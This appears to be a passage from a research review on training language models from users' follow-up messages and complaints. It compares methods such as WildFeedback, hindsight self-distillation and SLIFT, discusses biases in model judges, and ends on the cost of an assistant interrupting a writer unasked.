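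The first training results showed an improvement, but little of it came from the feedback itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search all of LMSYS-Chat-1M for feedback. In the conversations the researchers had read themselves, it flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model with no previous training in conversation, on about 8,400 responses that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original in 78% of comparisons. Training on randomly chosen responses instead gave 75%, so nearly all of the gain came from training on any conversations, whether or not users had praised the responses. Training on the praised responses together with responses users had called wrong, as examples to avoid, gave 79%. The training used only whether each message was positive or negative and ignored any reasons users gave.

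### Building preference pairs from complaints

WildFeedback makes use of what the complaint says. Shi and colleagues build each training example in four steps:

1. GPT-4 labels every user message with nine possible signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error or asking for a different style.
2. GPT-4 summarises what the feedback shows about the user's preferences, for example that the user wants concise and direct answers.
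3. The conversation up to the criticised response becomes the prompt, and that response becomes the rejected half of a preference pair.
4. GPT-4 writes the preferred half with the summary in its instructions, along with a reminder that the response should be safe.

The researchers included the reminder because some users ask for harmful things. In a second version of the dataset, the model in training writes both responses and sees the summary only when writing the one meant to be better. Small models often failed to follow the summary, so the researchers kept only pairs in which GPT-4 judged that response to be better. The dataset covers 20,281 conversations. The users never saw the new responses, so the "preferred" label is GPT-4's inference from their complaints.

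Shi and colleagues trained three small 2024 models on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset in which GPT-4 chose the better response to each request without input from users. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 requests with a reference model's answers. A score is the percentage of comparisons won, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

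| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, GPT-4's responses | UltraFeedback, GPT-4's responses | WildFeedback, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 38.3 |

Much of the improvement didn't depend on users. With GPT-4's responses, Phi 3 gained 10.6 points from WildFeedback and 8.2 from UltraFeedback. WildFeedback did better in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points, but the complaints may not be the cause. Its prompts come from real conversations and are about six times as long as UltraFeedback's, so they may be better training material. To isolate the effect of the complaints, the researchers would have had to train on the same conversations without the summaries.

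They also tested the models on 540 tasks from WildFeedback conversations that they had kept out of training. GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback to the one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of cases and the reverse in 38.8%. When GPT-4 also saw a summary of what the user had wanted, it preferred the WildFeedback model in 50.8% of cases. This test is fairer to the users, because a judge who doesn't know why someone complained can't tell whether a new response solves the problem. It still depends on the summaries being right, and GPT-4's verdicts matched people's only 57% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between people.

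### Hindsight self-distillation

WildFeedback needs a model to write a better response. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid this step in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They observe that a model can often fix its response after reading the user's complaint. Their method, *hindsight self-distillation*, trains the model to give, without seeing the feedback, the response it would have given after seeing it.

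Each training example consists of the conversation so far, x, the response, y, and the user's follow-up message, o. The model goes through the old response twice without writing anything new. The first time, its prompt contains only x. The second time, the prompt also contains o, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. Each time, the model computes how probable it finds every token of the response. The training signal for token y_i is

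A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

where π is the model's probability and y_<i is the part of the response before that token. If the follow-up makes a token more probable, A_i is positive and training reinforces the token. If the follow-up makes it less probable, A_i is negative and training discourages it.

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 and stopping there 0.4. After reading the complaint, it gives the comma 0.05 and stopping 0.95. The signal for the comma is then ln(0.05 / 0.6) = −2.48, which strongly discourages it. The probability of "YES" might rise from 0.8 to 0.9, a weak positive signal of 0.12. A thumbs-down on the whole response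 would also have counted against the correct "YES".

The method's loss compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those that the response didn't use:

L = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y_<i) )

The dot stands for every possible next token. The bar means that training holds the hindsight probabilities fixed, so that the model moves towards them and not the other way round. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At the comma it is

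0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.95) = 1.14

It reaches zero when the model gives the comma a probability of 0.05 without having seen the complaint. In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used the simpler signal A_i for the tokens in the response. On average this gives the same update if the model wrote the response itself. In logged conversations the model usually didn't write the response, so the update is only an approximation.

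The same calculation can filter out irrelevant messages. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals. When the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, all the signals were close to zero. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, but the results suggest that a developer could skip the error-prone step of searching for messages that contain feedback.

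The method would help the interrupted writer less. It trains the assistant only on the tokens of its response, so the reply "not while I'm typing" could change the wording of the rewrite but not the decision to interrupt, unless the assistant also generates that decision as text.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained around 50,000 follow-up messages from real users. They used only the raw conversations, without GPT-4's summaries or new responses. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. ArenaHard has one set of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, and another of creative writing prompts. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

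| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, instruction-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, also preference-tuned | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

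Qwen3-4B improved the most on AlpacaEval, by 8.2 points, but got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably, and the method can teach a model only what it already understands when it reads the complaint. Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Many of the other changes are too small to mean much. For example, IFEval has 541 prompts, so the rise from 80.2 to 80.4 is about one prompt.

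The logged responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models might have improved just by copying them. To check, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the responses. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the follow-ups must have contributed something. The experiment doesn't show how much of their contribution depended on the users' reasons, because it had no version that reduced each follow-up to a verdict.

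Choosing conversations with clear feedback helped. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, it scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval and 84.5 on IFEval, about half the gain from the chosen conversations. Its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

### Follow-ups as rewards

Hindsight self-distillation is closely related to reinforcement learning, with A_i in the role of a reward for each token. Under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model reads their messages, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that for a whole response

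log [ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Here r is the reward that describes what the user wants, Z is a normalising term, and the model never observes r. On those assumptions, training on the follow-up pushes the model towards what this user wants without a separate reward model. This also happens when the user wants something harmful, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method by itself doesn't distinguish harmful aims from harmless ones.

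*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning more explicitly. In one of its methods, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory response according to the user's follow-up, much as in WildFeedback. The other uses a reward model that also takes as input a description of the user, drawn from that person's earlier conversations, so the same response can earn a high reward for one user and a low one for another. Hindsight self-distillation doesn't distinguish between users in this way when it trains one model on everybody's conversations.

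### When "make it vegan" changes every recipe

Suppose a user asks for a lasagne recipe and then writes "make it vegan". Given that second message, the model assigns minced beef a much lower probability. Training then lowers the probability of minced beef even when the model sees only a request for lasagne. Users who were happy with the beef seldom say so, and many leave after one exchange, so the logs may contain little to counteract this effect.

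Stephan and colleagues, who used feedback about emails to a boss to show how easily models over-apply such remarks, also proposed a remedy called C3PO. It takes one piece of feedback and has a language model write some requests to which the feedback applies and others to which it doesn't. Training then changes the model's behaviour on the first group and keeps it close to the original on the second. They report that this reduced overgeneralisation by 30% compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, while the model followed the feedback about as well where it applied. But C3PO needs a clearly stated rule, and follow-up messages often mix several remarks.

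*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIFT to deal with such mixed messages. The original model first splits a message into parts that each make one point, then compares each part with the user's original task and assigns it to one of three classes. The table shows how this could work after a request for a lasagne recipe.

| Class | Test | Example | What it trains |
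|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement ("Fix") | Every fully valid answer must satisfy it | "You left out the oven temperature" | The default behaviour |
| Refinement ("Spec") | It fits the task, but a valid answer could omit it | "Make it vegan" | A second component that decides case by case |
| No lesson ("Null") | It is unclear, irrelevant, a new request or in conflict with the task | "What wine goes with it?" | Nothing |

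V(x) is the set of fully valid answers to task x, and V(x; c) is the set of those that also satisfy part c of the message. Part c is a requirement if V(x; c) = V(x), and a refinement if V(x; c) is smaller but not empty. Whether a part is a requirement or a refinement depends on the task as well as the wording. If the user had asked for a recipe for a vegan friend, "make it vegan" would be a requirement.

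SLIFT trains two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The first, called the Generalist, learns the requirements through hindsight self-distillation with an extra term. At each token, its loss is

KL(p_G ‖ p_H) + 0.5 × KL(p_G ‖ p_B)

where p_G contains the Generalist's probabilities, p_H those of the original model after it has read the requirements, and p_B those of the original model without any feedback. The last term discourages changes that the requirements don't call for.

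The second adapter, the Specialist, reads the task and the Generalist's answer. It outputs either KEEP or APPLY, and after APPLY it adds a short instruction that the Generalist follows in one revision. In one test, a user wanted an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard. The Generalist's draft met every request, but the Specialist advised shortening the opening and using two bullets so a busy manager could scan the email.

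To prepare the Specialist's training examples, the original model judges whether each refinement a user asked for was foreseeable. It may choose APPLY only if something in the task or the answer makes the refinement relevant. The user's later request for it doesn't count. An ordinary request for lasagne followed by "make it vegan" should therefore become an example of KEEP.

When Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to sort real users' messages this way, 19% of the parts were requirements, 43% were refinements and 38% contained no lesson. By this count, only about one part in five should change what the assistant does by default. Another language model independently classified a sample and agreed with 83 to 85% of the labels.

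The interrupted writer's complaint would probably be among the 38%, because SLIFT looks for properties of the answer to a task. The timing of a suggestion isn't such a property, and the writer never gave the assistant a task.

### What the sorting achieved

Li and colleagues trained models on two sources of feedback, MemoryBench and WildFB. In MemoryBench, a language model plays the user and writes the feedback. WildFB contains messages from real people in WildChat, and the researchers used 15,000 of them. The table shows scores for Ministral3-14B, an open model, with the full method and with parts of it removed.

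| Version | MemoryBench (simulated users) | IFEval (real users' feedback) | AlpacaEval (real users' feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Whole message gets one class | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Classes assigned without seeing the task | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| Requirements and refinements both train the Generalist | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
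| No Specialist, refinements discarded | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist trained without KEEP examples | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Qwen3-8B improved by similar amounts on IFEval and AlpacaEval, and by more on MemoryBench, from 49.2 to 55.9. Neither model's knowledge score changed by more than 0.2 points. In the same tests on real users' feedback, plain hindsight self-distillation made both models worse, contrary to the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

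The last row gives the clearest evidence on scope. A Specialist trained without any examples of leaving an answer alone lowered the IFEval score to more than eight points below the untrained model's. It presumably kept adding refinements that broke instructions the answer had already followed. The full Specialist intervened on only 14% of IFEval prompts and never on the knowledge test.

The case for keeping refinements out of the default is weaker. Sending them to the Generalist gave about the same scores as discarding them, slightly lower on MemoryBench and slightly higher on the other two tests. The experiment also measures general answer quality, not whether the model applied a lesson only where it belonged. A direct test would be to train on conversations in which people asked for vegan versions, then count how often the model left meat out of recipes for other people.

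Results with simulated users need to be discounted, because simulated users give much better feedback than people do. Li and colleagues had a language model check the first feedback message on each task. It judged 97% of the simulated messages fully usable, meaning they were relevant to the response, identified a problem, were specific and gave the assistant something to act on. Only 50% of the real messages passed. About a quarter of the real messages had nothing to do with the response. The gap remained when the researchers matched the kinds of task (97% to 54%), so different tasks don't explain it.

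### Adapting to one user

A developer could instead apply "make it vegan" only to the recipes of the user who said it. The developer can store the remark as text and add it to that user's later prompts, or train weights for that user.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the second option with simulated users. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user, played by Qwen3-8B, who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. The simulated user responded to each summary, and hindsight self-distillation updated the model as the exchanges continued. After 50 exchanges, the judge preferred the updated model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time, and this rose to more than 95% after 200 exchanges. The updated model matched or outperformed the same model with a full description of the user in its prompt. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. In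 another simulation, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

In both simulations, the model that played the user also judged the results. A simulated user responds to every answer and has fixed tastes, whereas a person might need months to give 50 comments on the same kind of text and might not want the same thing each time.

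Separate weights for every user also take up a lot of storage. A typical adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 84 million weights, or 168 megabytes at two bytes each, so a million users would need 168 terabytes. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a few adapters that many users share. Each adapter learns one way of helping, which they call a persona. For single answers, the personas are warm, impersonal, concise and thorough, based on what survey respondents said they wanted. For tutoring, one persona explains directly and the other guides the student with questions.

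To train the concise adapter, for example, Shen and colleagues have it answer a request. A larger model then criticises the answer, perhaps for burying the solution or leaving out a necessary step. The original model, given the critique and a description of the persona, supplies the target probabilities for each token, much as in hindsight self-distillation. If the larger model suggests no changes, the answer has no effect on training. For tutoring, the feedback is the next message from a simulated student. A separate program, the router, reads each new request or conversation and picks an adapter. It can also blend two, for instance when an answer should be both warm and concise.

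A model judge preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model with the chosen persona described in its prompt, with a win rate of 61.7% when ties count as half. Persona Learning from Feedback also beat adapters trained on the persona descriptions without critiques of particular answers, winning 59.6% of the time for single answers and 56.2% for tutoring. This comparison is more informative because it shows that the critiques added something that a general statement of the preference didn't contain. Skipping satisfactory answers had a win rate of 61% over training on every answer. As with SLIFT's KEEP examples, the model did better when training also took account of answers that needed no change.

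The tutoring system could also adapt when a simulated student's preference changed partway through a lesson, although the router could react only after the student's next message. Over the whole lesson, 76.7% of the student's replies contained no objection, compared with 79.2% for a version that knew about the change in advance.

Language models gave all the feedback in these experiments and also judged the answers. The single-answer tests also made the user's wishes easy to find, because the researchers had rewritten each request to state them, as in "Keep it friendly and short, please!" The router chose exactly the right personas for 426 of 499 such requests. It reads only the current request or conversation, so a product would still need to store a user's preferences, such as a liking for short answers, to use them in later conversations.

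Stored text also has weaknesses. On MemoryBench, Li and colleagues tested six systems that save past exchanges and retrieve relevant ones. With both models, every system scored lower on average than the model without memory. The test puts memory systems at a disadvantage because it measures general performance on new tasks, not whether the assistant remembers a returning user's wishes. *TellOnce* tested remembered corrections, and its coding agents often violated preferences even when these were written into their instructions.

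Storing a rule such as "not while I'm typing" as text still has a practical advantage over training it into the model's weights, because the writer can read the text, limit it to one document or delete it. The editing program could also enforce this rule, whatever the model has learned, by holding every suggestion until the writer has stopped typing for a few seconds. An adapter trained on the writer's corrections may work better for tastes that are hard to put into words, such as those about rhythm.

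## Conflicting tests of whether users' complaints help

Few experiments on follow-up messages separate the content of a complaint from the fact that someone complained. Liu and colleagues, who counted the feedback in WildChat, ran a training experiment that does, and found that the content helped on short questions and hurt on longer ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that complaints are very useful and that the language models usually used to judge such tests often miss the improvement.

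### Training with and without the content

Liu and colleagues collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write new responses in two ways. When writing *from scratch*, it saw only the request, so the complaint, like a thumbs-down, only identified a request that an earlier model had answered badly. When writing *with content*, it also saw the old response and the complaint. As a control, it answered randomly chosen requests from scratch.

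The researchers then trained two small 2023 models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new responses. They trained each version on 20,000 conversations and repeated the training five times. They also tried KTO, a method that accepts one-bit labels, to encourage the logged responses that users had praised and discourage those they had criticised.

GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MTBench has 80 two-part questions averaging 92 tokens. WildBench consists of real requests from the same source as WildChat, averaging 499 tokens. The researchers used 500 of them. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks, and WildBench scores can be negative.

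| Conversations | Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained model | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | One-bit labels (KTO) | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| | Random requests, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| | Complaints, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| | Complaints, with content | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
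| WildChat | One-bit labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| | Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| | Complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| | Complaints, with content | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MTBench, using the content of users' complaints raised the score in three of the four comparisons, by 0.15 to 0.55 points, and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered all four scores, by 4 to 20 points, and Vicuna scored worse than before training. Complaints also weren't a reliable guide to which requests to train on. When responses were written from scratch, training on requests that had led to complaints gave Vicuna better MTBench scores than training on random requests, but gave Mistral worse ones. It gave no improvement on WildBench.

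Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on a model's known failures may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or the difference may come from how fully people state their requests. WildBench requests tend to be clear and complete, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

The second explanation resembles the "make it vegan" problem, where the model learns to add conditions that nobody stated. Adding them might do little harm on a short question that leaves much unspecified, but it would lower the score on a long request that already lists what the user wants.

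Other features of the experiment may also have made the complaints' content look less useful. GPT-4o-mini identified the complaints, but in conversations the researchers had labelled in full, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any feedback. The researchers also didn't remove complaints that reflected one person's taste. And they gave GPT-4o-mini the old response only when it wrote with content, so the comparison tests the complaint and the old response together. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most of the old responses came from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, and GPT-4o-mini may have kept some of their structure and faults.

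### Planted errors and three levels of complaint

Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed that last difference by having a model revise the same response with and without the complaint. To be sure the complaints were correct, they planted the errors themselves. They took 500 hard requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed copies of each answer. One reversed a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name, number or software library for a wrong one, and one inverted a logical condition. Annotators checked 64 of the flawed answers and judged 92% to be clearly wrong.

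In one of the researchers' examples, the correct command for deleting inactive accounts from a database is `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`. The flawed version, `DELETE FROM users`, deletes every account. For each error, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short complaints of the kind a user might type. For this error, they could be "Add WHERE status = 'inactive'", "That deletes too much" and "Wrong".

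Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the flawed answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error. It always received the most detailed complaint, regardless of which one the revising model had been given.

| Complaint | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
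| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows directly compare a bare verdict with a reason. Telling the model what was wrong led to about 12 more fixes per 400 answers for Gemini 3 Flash and 25 more for Qwen3-8B. Adding the correction helped Qwen3-8B, the weaker model, most and accounted for almost half of its total gain. That part of the gain is weak evidence about reasons, because the user has already supplied the answer.

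The exact figures are uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's text gives a rise from 42.7% to 77.9%, while its tables give 49.2% to 80.8%. The middle rows also come from a smaller sample of 400 answers each. An appendix gives different numbers for Gemini 3 Flash at these levels: 81.7% with no complaint, 84.9% with a bare "wrong" and 90.9% when the model was told what was wrong. But in the appendix, a bare "wrong" reduced the share of reversed causes that the model fixed, from 84.8% to 79.6%. Perhaps a model told only that something is wrong sometimes changes the wrong thing.

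*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also shows how much models gain from knowing where they failed. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro met every requirement on 29.5% of the problems at the first attempt, and on only 31.3% after four rounds of revision without help. It reached 75.8% when it could see the whole checklist, and 94.7% when it was told which items it had failed. When the feedback covered only half of the checklist, models fixed those items but still struggled with the rest.

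Real complaints are messier than planted ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 from public conversation logs, after using Gemini 3 Flash to discard those that wouldn't apply to other users with the same question. The filter removed 52% of the complaints, and a human annotator who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. Giving the models the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

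### When the judge prefers the uncorrected answer

The same revisions looked much worse when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between them as a *model judge*. It now saw the conversation but not the complaint. The table shows its choices for all pairs, and for the pairs where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem.

| Errors and revising model | Pairs | Preferred the revision with the complaint | Preferred the one without | Tie |
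|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | All | 27.2% | 37.8% | 35.0% |
| | Only the complaint led to a fix (205) | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | All | 51.2% | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| | Only the complaint led to a fix (574) | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | All | 32.5% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| | Only the complaint led to a fix (215) | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | All | 35.0% | 51.8% | 13.2% |
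| | Only the complaint led to a fix (274) | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

If both revisions fixed the problem, the judge can be right to prefer the one written without the complaint, since it may be better in other ways. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that when only one revision fixed the problem, the judge should choose that one. On real complaints, the judge did so only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

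The database command shows how this could happen. Suppose the model receives the complaint "That deletes too much" and restores the missing condition, leaving the rest of the answer alone. Without the complaint, it adds headings, a reminder to back up the database and a paragraph on undoing mistakes, but keeps the command that deletes every account. The model that checks for the fix looks for the condition, so it passes the first revision and fails the second. The judge compares two fluent answers, and the second is better organised and apparently more careful. If the judge overlooks the command, it will choose the dangerous answer. A developer who builds preference pairs from such choices would train the assistant to prefer that answer.

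When an original answer and its copy differed only by a planted error, the judge chose the original 97 to 99% of the time. Its failures in that test could account for at most about half of the 93 planted errors that it misjudged after Gemini 3 Flash's revisions. In the other cases, it had been able to recognise the error but misjudged it when the two answers also differed in other ways.

Polish seems to be one of those differences. Complaints led to more changes of substance, while revisions without them more often changed tone, length or layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of revision by having Gemini 3 Flash revise an answer once without the complaint and then again with it. They compared the result with the same answer revised twice without the complaint. In 123 cases, only the version that used the complaint fixed the problem, but the judge preferred that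 version in just 34% of them. Other judges also favour layout more than people do. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), people and five model judges compared the same 30 pairs of texts. Four of the judges chose the version with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also propose that a model judges badly when it can't solve the problem itself. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions of planted errors. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72% when it had needed the complaint to fix it. The researchers speculate that complaints contain something the models haven't learned. A simpler explanation is that some errors are harder for a model to detect, whether it is revising or judging. The bias also isn't universal. In a smaller test with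 revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the judge chose the only corrected answer 95% of the time.

### Letting the judge see the complaint

A judge might do better simply by seeing what the user objected to. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three model judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. On claims that had to agree with a source text, where guessing would score 0.5, the best judge scored 0.587 without the source and the worst scored 0.775 with it. A user's complaint can similarly give a judge information that the answers lack or direct its attention to the relevant part of an answer.

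Liu and colleagues had already run this test on their own rewritten responses, using a reward model as the judge. Without the complaint in its input, the model scored the response written using the complaint's content above the one written from scratch in 19% of LMSYS-Chat-1M cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Including the complaint raised those figures to 48% and 44%. Hiding the complaint therefore explains most of the disadvantage in these comparisons, but even with it included, the responses that used its content had no advantage.

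Some complaints, such as the interrupted writer's, are about things that comparing texts cannot reveal. Personal needs are also hard for a model to judge. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 people as they used a research assistant that adapts to its user. These users found nine kinds of flaw that the researchers' automatic tests had missed, such as overstating a user's expertise. Model judges predicted the users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common answer.

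### Problems with the reply

The evidence for the bias on real complaints depends on knowing which revisions fixed the problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled those too. Its labels agreed well with people's for planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but kappa was only 0.24 for real complaints, based on 63 cases. Many of the pairs in which "only the complaint led to a fix" may therefore be mislabelled, and some of the judge's supposed mistakes may have been correct choices.

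The judge's choices give another reason for doubt. With planted errors, it preferred the revision Gemini 3 Flash wrote with the complaint in 27% of all pairs and in 55% of those where only that revision fixed the problem. With real complaints, the two figures were nearly the same, at 32.5% and 34.0%. This could mean that the judge couldn't see the fixes or that the labels were mostly noise. Having people compare the revisions could settle this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the answers too long and specialised for their annotators to compare.

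A revision can also fix what a user complained about without improving the answer. If the complaint is mistaken, a revision that follows it can still pass a check that the complaint was addressed, which is partly why models do so well when the test covers exactly what the feedback requested. *RefineBench* has the same limitation, because its checklists, like the planted complaints, are mostly sound, while real users can be wrong. Kumar and colleagues show how much worse bad feedback can make an answer. In one of their experiments, a model's answers met 84% of the constraints in its instructions. Revising them without feedback raised this to 87%, and an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. Feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions lowered it to 70%.

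Most importantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model. The model they used to revise responses was given the user's complaint, whereas a trained assistant has to respond better to new requests from people who haven't complained yet. They expect their findings to hold in training but didn't test this.

The judge's bias doesn't readily explain Liu and colleagues' training results either. Nobody had complained about the benchmark answers, so GPT-4 could not have missed a complaint. A general bias towards polished answers could have favoured models trained on responses written from scratch. But GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions, and on MTBench it mostly gave higher scores to models trained with content. Bias could explain the different results only if polish affected scores much more on WildBench than on MTBench.

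The way Liu and colleagues used the complaints is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues compared their SLIFT method, which sorts each complaint by how widely it should apply, with training models to imitate whole responses built from the same feedback. With simulated users, whose feedback was nearly always usable, imitation lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by about half a point, while SLIFT raised it. Good complaints can therefore fail to help when the training method is unsuitable. SLIFT also raised scores on IFEval, which are computed by a program and so don't depend on a judge's taste. On new requests like those in the real users' training conversations, however, the gain was small. A reward model rated Ministral3-14B's answers above the logged ones only about one percentage point more often after training than before.

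### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would measure later behaviour, with people as the judges. Researchers would start from real complaints and have one model revise each criticised response in four ways. The old response would be the same each time, and only the information about the user would differ:

- nothing about the user's reaction
- that the user was dissatisfied
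- the user's actual complaint
- a complaint from another conversation about a similar request

The borrowed complaint would test whether any plausible criticism works as well as the real one. The researchers would train one copy of an assistant on each set of revisions, using the same method and number of examples. They would then repeat the training using only complaints that apply to everyone. If the complaints' content helped only in this second round, much of the loss that Liu and colleagues found would be due to complaints that don't apply to everyone.

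Each new user would bring a request to a randomly chosen copy without knowing which one it was. The main measure would be how often users complained. If 10% complained about the copy trained on bare dissatisfaction and 8% about the copy trained on actual complaints, the researchers would need about 3,200 users per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some users would also choose between answers from two copies, and model judges would compare the same answers. If users preferred the copy trained on complaints and the judges did not, Don-Yehiya and colleagues would be right about both the value of complaints and the bias. If users saw no benefit over bare dissatisfaction, using better judges would not change that result.

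Researchers could test whether complaints help without needing a judge. They would first give an assistant a bad habit, such as leaving the condition out of commands that delete records. They would then train it on users' complaints about its commands for some databases and have a program check its commands for others. The program should also count how often the assistant adds a condition when the user wants to delete everything.

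## Field studies of assistants that offer help unasked

The experiments on follow-up messages all involve replies that somebody had requested. An assistant that offers help unasked, like the one that interrupted the writer, has to decide whether to interrupt as well as what to propose.

### The cost of an interruption

An interface is called mixed-initiative if either the person or the program can start an exchange. Eric Horvitz's work on such interfaces, from 1999, treats interrupting as a decision under uncertainty. As Kotalwar, Borchers and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, the program weighs the value of acting against the cost of interrupting, without knowing for certain what the user is trying to do. In a simple form, the rule is to offer help when

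p × b > c

where p is the probability that the user wants the help, b is the benefit if they do, and c is the cost of the interruption, which the user pays either way.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the writer wants a rewrite, and a welcome rewrite saves 60 seconds. The expected benefit is 24 seconds. If an interruption takes up 10 seconds of the writer's time at a pause and 45 seconds in mid-sentence, the assistant should offer the rewrite at a pause, where the expected net gain is 14 seconds. The same offer in mid-sentence would lose the writer 21 seconds on average.

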